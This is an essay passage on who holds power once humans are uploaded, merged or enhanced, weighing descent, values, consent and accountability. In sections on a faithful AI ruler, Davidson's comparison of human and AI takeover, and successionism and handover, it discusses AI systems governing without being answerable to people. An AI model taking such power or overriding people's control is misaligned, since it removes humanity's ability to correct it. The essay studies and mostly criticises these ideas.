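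Partly merged minds are even harder to count. Two minds that exchange a few facts a day are still two voters, and two that share every memory and thought may be one, but there is no obvious point in between where the number changes. A merged mind might also have several streams of conscious thought that draw on the same memories. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo asks how connected minds would disturb individualistic ways of thinking about what people owe each other. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman for adapting ideas from human rights to a world where they may no longer make sense.

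Sotala and Valpola suggest that, at the extreme, it might be more useful to ask which preferences controlled the world's assets than which individuals did. One could still measure influence, because a merged mind can own 40% of something even if nobody can say how many people it contains. One could also ask whether anyone outside the merged mind had lost their say. If everyone had joined freely, nobody would be outside it. But if only a thousand people had joined and then taken control, everyone else would have lost power, whether the law counted the merged mind as one voter or a thousand.

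### Why uploads may never take over the economy

Hanson's forecast requires uploads to be cheaper than the alternatives. Running an upload on 20,000 chips, at an assumed $1 an hour each, would cost $20,000 an hour, more than even an excellent lawyer charges. The cost would have to fall about a thousandfold before copying could push many wages down.

AI systems without a human original could take the work before uploads do. Hanson's 1994 essay was titled *If Uploads Come First*, and his book assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. That now looks wrong. Belkin observes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that machine learning has led to digital intelligence and brain measurement has not. According to the 2026 memo, AI able to do the full range of human mental work will almost certainly arrive before uploads. Even with that AI's help, the first upload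 would probably take at least another year, because technicians would have to test the method on mice and then scan a human brain.

Hanson replied to this objection some years ago in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Old technologies often survive alongside new ones, as walking has alongside cars. Uploads could run on the same fast hardware as AI, so he expected them to keep many tasks that brains do well. He thought his book would still be a useful guide if uploads earned only 10% of the world's income. He had put the chance that it would be useful at 5% or more, and he raised that to 80%.

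This reply assumes that AI will improve gradually as many separate tools accumulate. Hanson thought it crazy to expect one team to invent a general system that suddenly did almost everything better than its rivals. He was partly right, since several companies now have leading models. But each of those models can do a wide range of work, which leaves fewer tasks for uploads than he expected. Access to the same chips as AI would not help an upload much if she needed thousands of times as many.

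Caplan raises a different objection in another Econlib post (2016). He expects that if employers copied only a few people, they would choose humble workaholics with little personal life, so an upload economy would differ little from one run by ordinary AI. This is plausible for routine jobs, though a firm might want its managers to be more independent. It is also unclear how much such selection would change human values.

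Even if these objections are right, unmodified workers may not be safe. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models machines in general, which at first make people's work more valuable but can eventually replace it. Wages then fall with the price of computers. People could therefore lose their wages to AI in much the same way as to copied people, although the AI would never have been human.

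Uploads could also gain political power even if they were too expensive to employ as workers. A dictator might pay $20,000 an hour to run as an upload and stay in office after his body died.

### Would humanity hold power?

Suppose Hanson is right, and the world is run by 1,000 clans, each made up of a billion uploaded copies of one person. Eight billion unmodified people live well on their investments but have no say. If uploads are human, then humans make every important decision, so humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

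Carlsmith's premise that nearly all of humanity loses power gives a less certain result, because it depends on whether copies are counted. If every copy counts, the unmodified people are only 0.8% of humanity, so the premise seems false, and copying has changed the answer in the same way that it can win an election. If only originals count, 1,000 people have kept power and eight billion have lost it, so the premise is true.

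Counting every copy also greatly exaggerates how many uploads have power. Hanson expects most of an upload economy's work to be done by "spurs", copies who start work in the morning and retire or end by evening. A spur who spends her one day checking contracts governs nothing. Bostrom and Shulman warn that copying an unusually compliant person, even with that person's consent, could create an "enormous exploited underclass". One clan of copies might therefore include both the president and most of the people with no influence over him.

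So an oligarchy of 1,000 humans, rather than humanity as a whole, would hold power in this world. Making more copies of them would not give anyone else a say. It would be different if billions of people had uploaded and no clan could dominate the rest. Copies who lived apart for decades might become people with views of their own, which could make some difference, but the eight billion people who had never been copied would still have no vote.

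## Would changed people still hold human values?

Somebody who held the value criterion would judge a world run by 1,000 clans of copies by what the clans wanted, not by how many people had a say in it. She might think humanity had done fairly well if the clans still cared about friendship, fairness and other people's suffering, and governed accordingly. But if they cared only about output, she would think humanity had lost nearly everything, even though every copy remembered being human.

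She starts with why people want humans in control. Whoever runs the world will shape it to suit their own values, and people prefer human rulers because they expect humans to want roughly the right things. If that is the only reason, a human body or a human past is just evidence of what somebody is likely to want, and someone who knew the ruler's values directly would not need it.

The criterion of holding human values explains why it is little comfort that a tyrant is human. But humans, including torturers and nurses, value very different things. Supporters of the criterion therefore usually mean the values that people would have if they knew the facts and thought carefully, and they hope that most people would then agree.

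Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds a strong version of this view. As Carlsmith reports in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he believes that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

### How a small difference could ruin the future

Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile, because losing one part of what people care about could ruin the rest. For example, beings who never got bored might repeat a single perfect experience forever, and beings who didn't care whether their experiences were real might spend eternity inside machines that fed them pleasant illusions.

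A small difference in values does this much damage only if someone powerful searches very hard for whatever scores highest by their own standard. Suppose Ben judges a life by its happiness alone, while Ana multiplies happiness by contact with reality.

| | Happiness | Contact with reality | Ben's score | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull job | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| A good marriage | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
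| A perfect illusion | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Ana and Ben agree about jobs and marriages, so they might never notice that their values differ. They would find out when Ben gained the power to put everyone in the illusion. Two standards can agree over a familiar range and disagree completely at the extremes, a problem that writers on AI call extremal Goodhart.

The result depends on Ana multiplying the two scores. If she added them instead, the illusion would get 1,000 from her as well, and she would have little reason to complain. So values are fragile in this way only if each part is essential, and nobody has shown that human values generally work like that. Carlsmith also quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who objects that human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn to draw faces don't leave out the noses. Yudkowsky's examples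 each remove a whole value, but real differences might be milder.

### The same test applied to people

Carlsmith asks why anyone should apply this argument only to AI. It seems to work just as well for humans:

1. Somebody may gain enough power to reshape the world to suit their values, with nobody able to stop them.
2. With that much power, even a slight difference from Ana's values would produce a future that Ana found almost worthless.
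3. Other people's values differ from Ana's, at least slightly.
4. So Ana should fear such power in other people's hands for the same reason that she fears it in an AI's.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with perfect illusions, or with the same bliss repeated forever. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would waste the future almost as thoroughly as an AI that turned everything into paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Selfish people can disagree as badly without any theory, because each wants good things for themselves.

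Taken far enough, the argument implies that Ana can trust nobody. She would even have to fear what she might do next week, because reading a book or falling in love might shift her values a little.

Carlsmith is exploring where some common assumptions lead, and he does not accept that conclusion himself. He thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than a paperclip maker would. The conclusion could also be avoided if people's values would converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. An engineer with false beliefs about a bridge may discover her mistake when it falls down, but nothing similar happens to somebody with strange values.

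Oddly, the argument gives no special reason to fear enhanced, merged or uploaded people for having changed. An upload who kept exactly the values she had before the scan would fail the test if she became powerful enough, and so would an unmodified dictator. In this argument, changing people is dangerous mainly because it might give them that much power.

Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem is partly about the balance of power. Courts, elections and rivals help people with different values live together peacefully, so people seldom have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. He adds that a balance is not enough by itself, because a world divided among makers of staples, thumbtacks and paperclips could have little worth living for even without a dictator.

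### Newcomers who want different things

In the comments on Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* in January 2024, Matthew Barnett argued that if humans really have different values, ordinary population growth fills the world with people who want other things, which everyone already alive should regard as a loss of power. Yet he doubted that a selfish person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, although her share of power would be ten times as large. He also doubted that she would be worse off among 80 billion agents of human-level ability, 90% of them AI systems, unless those systems were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or inclined to unite against people.

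The reply works well for newcomers who join an existing society. A larger population can invent and trade more, so someone with a smaller share may still get more of what she wants. Children also learn many of their values from the people around them, and they are born unable to take power by force. The first few thousand uploads might be just as harmless if they obeyed the same laws as everyone else and had to earn a living.

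The analogy weakens as differences in power grow. Barnett also considers a world where 8 billion humans live alongside 8 billion AI systems that are, on average, nine times as powerful. Humans would then hold a tenth of all power, which might be tolerable if the AI systems checked one another. But Carlsmith's argument concerns someone who needs nothing from anyone and whom nobody can stop, and no human has ever been in that position. Barnett shows that having different values doesn't by itself make a newcomer dangerous, but he doesn't show that those values would be harmless in a ruler without rivals.

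It also matters which values differ. In another essay in the same series, Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding woman who loves paperclips and stacks boxes of them in her backyard, but is no threat to her neighbours. An upload with strange tastes and a firm commitment to leaving other people alone might be a safer ruler than one with ordinary tastes and no such commitment. This suggests a milder value criterion, which would require only that the values that protect other people survive whatever changed the ruler.

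### Editing a mind

The most direct way to change someone's values would be to edit them, and an upload might be able to edit her own much as people now change the settings on a phone. Suppose an uploaded surgeon finds that grief for her patients slows her down, so she deletes it. A year later she says she is glad she did. Her report is weak evidence that she chose well, because she is unlikely to miss grief once she can't feel it.

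Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests a precaution he calls a safety pact. Before changing herself, the surgeon would authorise trusted people to reverse the change if they believed her earlier self would not have approved. An upload could even give this job to an unedited copy of herself, who would still have her old values.

Other people might also want to edit her. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether she consents, understands what will happen and is free to refuse, and also what method they use. He is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but he would not let them do it by adjusting his brain. He allows exceptions in emergencies. If a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is with a dart that permanently makes him kind, Carlsmith thinks firing it is permissible, just as shooting him would be.

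### Selection without anyone changing their mind

Human values could also lose their influence without anyone editing them. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads pay specialised software to do more of their thinking, starting with arithmetic, then putting their thoughts into words, and finally running their personal lives. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient, and rivals gradually displace them. The result might be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the winners are conscious but do nothing except dull work, because jokes, love and music no longer help anyone to compete.

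Even a small growth advantage could turn a tiny minority into the majority. If 1% of uploads were willing to give up all leisure, and the ratio of their numbers to everyone else's grew by 10% a year, they would make up half of the population after about 48 years and 99% after about 96.

Bostrom offers this scenario to weaken the belief that we can rely on evolution to lead somewhere good, not as a prediction. He points out that human desires are poorly adapted to modern conditions, since hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible by donating to sperm banks. Slow human reproduction has helped limit the consequences of this mismatch, but selection could act far faster on the copied workers in an economy like Hanson's.

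The value criterion handles these scenarios better than the descent criterion. Every upload in the second scenario might once have been human, so a count based on descent would show humanity in charge while almost everything people love disappeared. Bostrom does not object to minds running on silicon, but he thinks the first scenario would be a catastrophe because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He would also regret a world where playful, affectionate minds survived but controlled a shrinking share of resources, because other agents would use up what those minds could have enjoyed.

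He thinks it would be impractical to prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from arising, since some people alive now would happily choose that life. He prefers to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that keep room for love and play. But a country that did this would fall behind countries that did not. He concludes that controlling evolution in the long run would require a **singleton**, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

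A singleton would have serious drawbacks. Bostrom acknowledges that it could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. It would also remove the rivals who, in Carlsmith's account, protect people from having to live under one another's values.

### Telling growth from loss

Reflection is the most hopeful way for values to change, because people can come to want better things as they understand more. But as Carlsmith explains in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson thinks that competition, accident and new technology have changed human values dramatically, and that reason has played little part so far. He expects further change even without AI, so future humans might want things that would appal people today.

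Carlsmith points out that it proves little if people are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix everyone's values in advance, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Beings who loved suffering would be glad of the process that made them love it. He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would have been glad of how values changed. By Aristotle's own standards, abolishing slavery was an improvement if he would have come to agree once somebody explained why slavery is wrong, and a loss if he would have understood everything and still been horrified.

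This is a good test, but it would be hard to apply to radical enhancement. An unmodified woman might be unable to follow the reasons that persuaded her enhanced self. Making her intelligent enough to follow them might also change what she cared about, and her agreement would then not show that her original values supported the enhancement. If Agar is right that radically enhanced people could lose touch with much of what they once valued, this difficulty would arise in the cases where the test is most needed.

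A person could enhance herself gradually, so that each version had to justify herself only to the one before. But she can accept every step and still reject where they lead. If a ruler's concern for strangers fell by 1% a year, no single year's change would alarm her, yet after a century she would have only about 37% of it left. An unedited copy of her from the first year would notice the difference, but that copy might also veto a real improvement because she couldn't understand it.

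The test also requires an earlier person with settled values. Carlsmith observes that young children don't yet have settled values and that adults are still partly unformed. Someone enhanced from birth would have no earlier self to consult. A change is more likely to be growth if the person changed for reasons she could have rejected and still understands what she gave up, though even then it could be a mistake.

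### Lewis on the power of one generation over the next

A copy with a permanent veto would let one moment govern all later ones, and C. S. Lewis feared something similar on a larger scale. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's growing power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Aeroplanes, for example, let some people refuse to carry a passenger and let others bomb him. Contraception and selective breeding let people alive now decide who will live later.

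Lewis then imagined a generation that could give its descendants any minds it liked. Those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, even with wonderful machines, because somebody else had already decided how they would use those machines. Within the ruling generation, the choice might belong to just a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the Conditioners.

Lewis thought that parents and teachers had always shaped children by passing on a morality they also had to obey, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners would instead design a morality for others, as a poultry-keeper manages birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Because the Conditioners could manufacture any sense of duty they liked, they would have no duty to guide their choice and would fall back on their impulses. Lewis said that such people "are not men at all". This is a severe form of the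 value criterion, since it excludes people with human bodies and human parents for stepping outside human morality.

Carlsmith rejects much of this argument. He distinguishes creating a person from altering an existing one. Suppose somebody can create either Alice, who would love paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy. Choosing Bob does not enslave him. Breaking into the house of an existing Alice and altering her brain until she loved joy would be very different. Bob is also no less free if his creator can predict what he will do, since nobody is threatening him and he acts for his own reasons. Carlsmith also denies that people must lose their values once they see those values as part of nature. A woman who could make herself love cruelty can refuse because she cares about those who would suffer.

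These are good replies, but the distinction helps less with altered humans than with future generations. Embryo selection resembles choosing Bob. But adults already exist before they take enhancements, connect to an AI or upload their minds, so a company that quietly reshaped their values would be treating them like Alice.

Carlsmith's criticism also doesn't refute Lewis's point about who holds the power. Carlsmith thinks a small group might become able to set the values of everyone who came later, and could do it tyrannically without making anyone unhappy. For example, a dictator might fill the future with contented copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Refusing to influence the future would not solve the problem, because it would leave people's values to chance, natural selection or less scrupulous people.

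This is awkward for the value criterion, because the surest way to ensure that human values always guide the future might be to lock in the ones we hold now. If a generation in Aristotle's time had done that, it might have locked in its acceptance of slavery.

### A faithful AI and an unfaithful human

If only values matter, the ruler does not have to be human. An AI that reliably cared about everything people care about would qualify, while an uploaded president who had deleted her concern for others would not.

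In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson suggests that something like this could happen. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can try to reward AI only for good behaviour. A human who took over the world would probably be worse than average, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI takeover would also be a bad sign, because it would mean the AI's training had failed in at least one important way. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

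*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* relies partly on how kind AI models seemed in January 2025, which is a poor guide to what a system with absolute power would do. It concedes that later models might learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalls that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

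However likely a faithful AI ruler is, the possibility of one is a serious problem for the value criterion as a definition of human control. If the AI governs superbly and nobody can overrule it, people's lives go well, but humanity is completely disenfranchised in Bales's sense. Similarly, an orphan's money is safe with a wise trustee, but she doesn't control it.

The criterion treats holding human values and answering to people as the same thing. An AI that only holds human values acts on its own prediction of what people would want, as the dead founder's simulation did. People stay in control only if the AI answers to them, which requires it to change course when they change their minds, even if it thinks they are mistaken.

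A defender of the criterion could say that people lose nothing important under the AI that merely holds human values, if it does what they would all have chosen. But many people want to make their own decisions, so an AI faithful to all their values would presumably hand some decisions back. Control is also a safeguard, because nobody can be sure what an AI or an edited upload really wants. Like Ana and Ben, a ruler and her subjects might agree for years before discovering a disastrous difference, and people who still had control could then do something about it.

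The value criterion therefore fails as a definition of who is in control, but it is still a reasonable way to judge what they do. An electorate of enhanced people who had lost all interest in music and friendship would still be governing themselves, just as voters are when they choose a terrible policy. Unenhanced critics could fairly call this a loss, but it would not show that humans had lost power.

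## Who may decide that changed people count, and what of those who refuse?

Critics of an electorate of enhanced people might also ask whether anyone agreed to create it. Carlsmith would care about the answer, because *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* covers only unintended disempowerment. He thinks some AI systems may eventually have a just claim to political rights, and he denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the systems they build. But he wants people not to lose control before they are mature enough to understand the alternatives and choose among them.

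The same condition could apply to changed people. If humanity knowingly chose to let uploads govern, its loss of power might not be a catastrophe in his sense. But humanity is not a single agent, and most people would decide about implants and uploading for themselves, as patients, workers or parents.

### When many choices don't make one choice

Individual choices can produce an outcome nobody chose, even if each choice is free and well informed. Suppose 100 lawyers compete for the same clients. Getting an implant lowers a lawyer's wellbeing by 10 points because of the price, surgery and risk. She gains 30 points from extra business if she alone has one, and loses 30 from lost business if she alone lacks one.

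| | The others have no implants | The others have implants |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | −30 |
| She gets one | +20 | −10 |

Each lawyer does better with an implant whatever the others do, so all 100 get one and end up at −10, although they would all have preferred to stay at 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lawyer chose her implant, but if they had voted beforehand, they would have voted against allowing implants.

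This result assumes that implants only move business from one lawyer to another. If the implants also improved everyone's legal work, and this was worth 15 points to each lawyer, they would all end up at +5 and a vote would have gone the same way as their separate choices. Literacy, for example, gave the first readers an advantage over their neighbours, but people also benefit from their neighbours being able to read.

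People can also drift into a change without deciding to make it. In The Nation, Torres argues that merging with AI has begun this way, as students hand their thinking over to chatbots. Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used AI to produce a whole assignment, and about two thirds raised their hands. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of them could have had the same classmate in mind. But if Torres is right about the drift, Carlsmith's condition would fail even if no AI seized power.

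A vote would at least make the decision collective, but it is hard to say who should hold the vote. The philosopher Allen Buchanan asks whether a "reasonably liberal and democratic society" may permit biomedical enhancement. A reviewer of his book *Beyond Humanity?* objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the effects would reach the whole species. The reviewer adds that a majority vote shows what most people want, but not that it is justified.

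Requiring everyone's agreement would be no better, because one person could then deny an implant to everybody else. Wide agreement among many countries, with a way to stop if things went badly, is probably the most anyone could ask for. Even that would not bind people who voted no the way their own consent would.

### When refusing costs a career

Choices about enhancement may also be less free than they look. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes two ways one person's voluntary enhancement could put pressure on others. Someone may have to enhance herself just to keep her standard of living. Voluntary use might also weaken people's objections until a government, seeing how productive enhanced workers were, made enhancement compulsory.

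Employers could add to the pressure. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* raises the possibility that contracts could set working hours by a worker's measured mental load, and that employers and insurers could penalise people who refuse. The armed forces are a harder case because soldiers rely on one another to stay alive. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* points out that a soldier who declines an enhancement might lose promotions or good assignments, or seem disloyal, even if no officer ordered him to accept it.

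Some of this may not be coercion. A manager who tells a lawyer to get an implant or lose her job is threatening her, but a rival who wins her clients by doing better work is not. Few people would say that clerks were coerced into learning to type. But a clerk could stop typing when she went home, while the lawyer would need surgery to remove her implant, and until then its maker could go on updating the AI inside it.

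A surgeon can reasonably treat the lawyer's consent as valid if the lawyer understands the operation and nobody has threatened her. But her consent is much weaker evidence of what humanity wants, because it shows that she prefers an implant to losing her clients, not that she prefers a world with implants to one without them.

Governments could reduce the disadvantages of refusing enhancement. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them, and a similar law could stop employers from asking about implants. Such a law could not stop clients from preferring a faster, enhanced lawyer to one who had refused. A government could replace her lost income, but she would still lose whatever influence came with her work.

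Torres quotes Ray Kurzweil's warning that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If Kurzweil is right, a later poll might find that nearly everyone approved of the change, but it would be poor evidence of consent because the people who objected would be missing from it.

### Who votes on who belongs?

Suppose a country has 40 unmodified adults and 60 uploads, and holds a referendum on whether uploads are citizens. All the uploads vote yes, as do 10 of the unmodified adults. The proposal passes by 70 to 30 if everybody's vote counts, but fails by 30 to 10 if only the unmodified adults' votes do. The country cannot decide who may vote without first answering the question on the ballot. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

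Leaving the decision to people whose membership nobody disputes can be very unfair. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted in favour by about the same margin. For the twelve years in between, women had to live with a decision about their own standing that they had no part in making.

If uploaded people can vote on the question and can copy themselves, they could gain votes by making copies before polling day. The best solution is probably to decide before anybody has uploaded. Everyone affected would already be an undisputed citizen, and many would not know whether they would later upload or refuse, so they would have a reason to protect both groups. Their decision would have to be open to revision, because they would know less about uploads than people who had dealt with them.

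Enhanced and merged people would already be citizens, so they don't need a vote on whether they still count. Holding one would wrong them even if they won.

### Could enhanced people come to count for more?

People who refuse enhancement might face a worse problem if changed people counted for more than they did. Buchanan distinguishes **moral standing**, which a being has if it matters in its own right, from **moral status**, which can be higher or lower. He thinks a person's status depends on whether she can act on reasons and answer to other people for what she does, and that getting better at this doesn't raise it. In *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn from Considering Their Possibility?* (2015), Neiders compares this to a driving licence, which gives a brilliant driver the same right to use the road as a mediocre one.

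If Buchanan is right, no amount of enhancement could produce a **post-person**, a being with higher moral status than a person. Nicholas Agar disagrees. He accepts that moderate improvements leave a person's status unchanged, but thinks very large ones might take somebody across a second threshold. Neiders replies that proposing another threshold is not enough without also showing that the ability to act on reasons changes in kind at some point, rather than merely improving.

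*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* makes the bolder claim that people who base moral status on respect for such abilities must accept that radically enhanced people have a higher status. This claim has some merit, because people rank themselves above dogs partly for reasoning better, and a woman who was never biased or weak-willed might rank herself above ordinary people for a similar reason.

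Buchanan has a good answer, which is that being able to understand reasons at all changes how others must treat someone. They have to reason with him instead of managing him like an object, and they can hold him responsible for what he does. It is hard to think of anything comparable he would gain by reasoning a hundred times better. He and the woman who is never biased still have to keep their promises to each other.

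Enhancement might even lower a person's moral status. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* links status to vulnerability, and suggests that radically enhanced people could come to control their own mental states. A man who could switch off grief or fear does seem to need less protection from them, but it would be odd to conclude that he mattered less, since a stoical patient has the same right to refuse an operation as a frightened one.

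On Buchanan's view, people who refuse enhancement aren't lesser beings, but they aren't guaranteed any power either. Children have the same basic moral status as adults and still can't vote. John Stuart Mill wanted nearly all adults to have a vote, but in 1861 he proposed giving educated people more than one. Enhanced people could propose extra votes for themselves without claiming to be post-persons. If they lived for 1,000 years, they could also argue that a decision about the next century's climate affected them more than it affected anybody who would die in forty years.

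Buchanan also doubts that post-persons would necessarily be bad for everyone else. If they were morally better than ordinary people, they would understand why others wanted to run their own lives, and would interfere less. But this depends on whether they are kinder as well as cleverer, and a company that sold implants to traders would have little reason to make the traders kinder.

### Do people who refuse share in other people's power?

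In the earlier invented tally of influence, unmodified humans held 5% and humanity as a whole held 75% by the descent criterion. Changed humans held the other 70%, though some might tell the unmodified people that this share is partly theirs because other humans hold it.

In the 1760s, British politicians used a similar argument to defend taxing the American colonists. Neither the colonists nor most people in Britain could vote for Parliament, but its defenders said that its members **virtually represented** everyone because they looked after the interests of the whole empire. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that a tax that hurt a British man without a vote usually hurt his neighbours with votes too, so they had a reason to oppose it, but a tax on Americans did not hurt British voters and might even save them money.

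Dulany's reply suggests testing whether changed people represent those who refuse by asking whether both would suffer from the same bad laws. Enhanced and merged people eat food, breathe air and grow old, so they would suffer from most of the bad laws that hurt everyone else. Uploads could let air pollution double, or turn farmland over to data centres, without falling ill or going hungry themselves. Shared interests would therefore protect unmodified people much better under enhanced or merged rulers than under uploaded ones.

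Shared interests aren't enough, though. Edmund Burke, who thought virtual representation could work well, wrote in 1792 that it would not last long unless the people concerned also had some real representatives. Unmodified people have some share in an enhanced minister's power if they can elect and remove her, even if they lack her abilities. If they can't, then although she is human, they have no more share in her power than Swiss women had in the votes of Swiss men.

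Under this test, power counts as belonging to people who refuse to change if whoever holds it is accountable to them. They might have more control over an AI system they could overrule than over their own uploaded relatives.

People who refuse to change could still live good lives. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America and do without much modern technology. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed them to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, and Congress has exempted many of them from Social Security. They have little influence over national policy, partly by choice, since they can vote and many don't. They also depend on a state that other people run. Their neighbours, who have the same kind of bodies and minds, have so far been willing to make exceptions for them.

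### Successors, transformed humans and handover

Some people think it won't matter for long who refuses, because humanity should give way to something better. In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Sigal Samuel describes a symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", held in New York in September 2025. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He asked why people should stand in the way if AI could carry the flame further.

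**Successionism** is the view that AI should inherit the future, even if humans die out. **Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to change themselves and so go on in a new form. Samuel also met people she calls posthumanists, who want humans to give rise to descendants that leave humanity behind. A transhumanist can say that the new beings count as human because they descend from humans. An AI built from scratch was never human, so a successionist has to appeal to its abilities or values instead.

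Torres (2026) warns in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "AI successionism" hides how much that view has in common with transhumanism. Sam Altman does not seem to be a successionist, since he wants people to merge with AI, but Torres thinks his plans would also end with *Homo sapiens* dying out. The distinction still matters for consent, because a transhumanist can ask each person whether she wants to change, while a successionist wants a future that nobody alive now would live to see.

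The best argument for succession starts from something many people accept, that a being's species is not what makes its life good. AI minds might one day be conscious, and happier, wiser and kinder than people. They could live in far greater numbers and in places where humans would die. Parents already leave the world to children they cannot control and hope those children will surpass them. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he used to believe in succession and now rejects it, but still finds the arguments for it compelling. He points out that nothing in science guarantees that humans will always be superior to machines.

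That is true, but it shows only that better minds are possible. Playing the violin better than her neighbour does not give a woman the right to take his violin. Successionists also need to explain why the new minds could not live alongside humans, who would need only a tiny share of a much larger economy. The comparison with children is weak here too, because parents bring their children up, and children do not usually replace parents who are still in good health. Since no test can show whether an AI is conscious, people might give up the world to successors who felt nothing.

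One researcher at an AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AI systems learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This argument is much worse than Faggella's. A model trained on a dead woman's diary preserves something of her, but few people would say that she had survived.

Transhumanists have an easier case than successionists because enhancement doesn't require anyone to die or step aside. A woman who chooses a better memory keeps her friends and her plans. Samuel rejects successionism but agrees that humans have always been changing, and says that even farming reshaped people's jaws. In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, Bakewell objects that transhumanists treat present-day humanity as something to leave behind. That may be true of those who want to become gods, but someone can want a better memory without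 despising people who are forgetful.

In The Nation, Torres asks who would own the computers that uploads run on, and predicts that technology billionaires would never let ordinary people join them. Torres distinguishes the "coexistence view", that unmodified people could live alongside posthumans, from the "replacement view", that posthumans should take their place. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because posthumans would want the resources used by people who were no longer useful.

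The prediction about access may be wrong, since companies usually want more customers, and mobile phones reached poor countries within a couple of decades. But the first people to merge might need only a few years' advantage to secure their position. Torres is also too quick to conclude that useless people would die out, since many states spend heavily on people who will never be able to work. Still, Torres is right that unmodified people would be living by somebody else's permission, and they would have lost their power even if that permission were never withdrawn.

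A third proposal, **handover**, would keep humans alive and comfortable but let an AI decide the direction of civilisation. It resembles rule by a faithful AI, except that people would agree to it in advance. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. An employee of a large AI company told her that he did not prefer permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it from arriving. Accepting handover for lack of an alternative would hardly satisfy Carlsmith, who wanted a path that people had chosen.

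Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is a rough guess, since Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks at the time. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denies supporting handover. Williams says the public strongly dislikes the idea.

Elon Musk, who once promoted merging as a way to keep up with AI, wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought Musk meant that machines should replace people.

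*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such views spread because people find the risks of AI painful to think about, and so are drawn to ideas that make replacement seem noble or inevitable. This is plausible, but it cannot show that successionists are wrong, since the belief that humans will always stay in charge is comforting too.

### Where the law draws the line now

Some existing rules would affect an upload, though lawmakers have not had to decide what an upload is. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. For some uses of face recognition and similar technology, at least two overseers must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers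 moved to postpone them.

In law, a natural person is a human being, not a company. A merged woman would plainly be one, so she could oversee an AI even if her implant did most of the checking. Two merged reviewers could satisfy the two-person rule even if both relied on the same company's software, which might make the same mistake in both reviews. An upload would probably not be a natural person. She might even need a human overseer of her own, because she could count as an AI system under the Act, which broadly defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions.

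Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, parts of the environment and inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. An upload's lawyer could argue that her client's intelligence was not artificial, since it came from a human brain. That argument would fail under a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, which defines AI to include software that simulates humanlike thinking.

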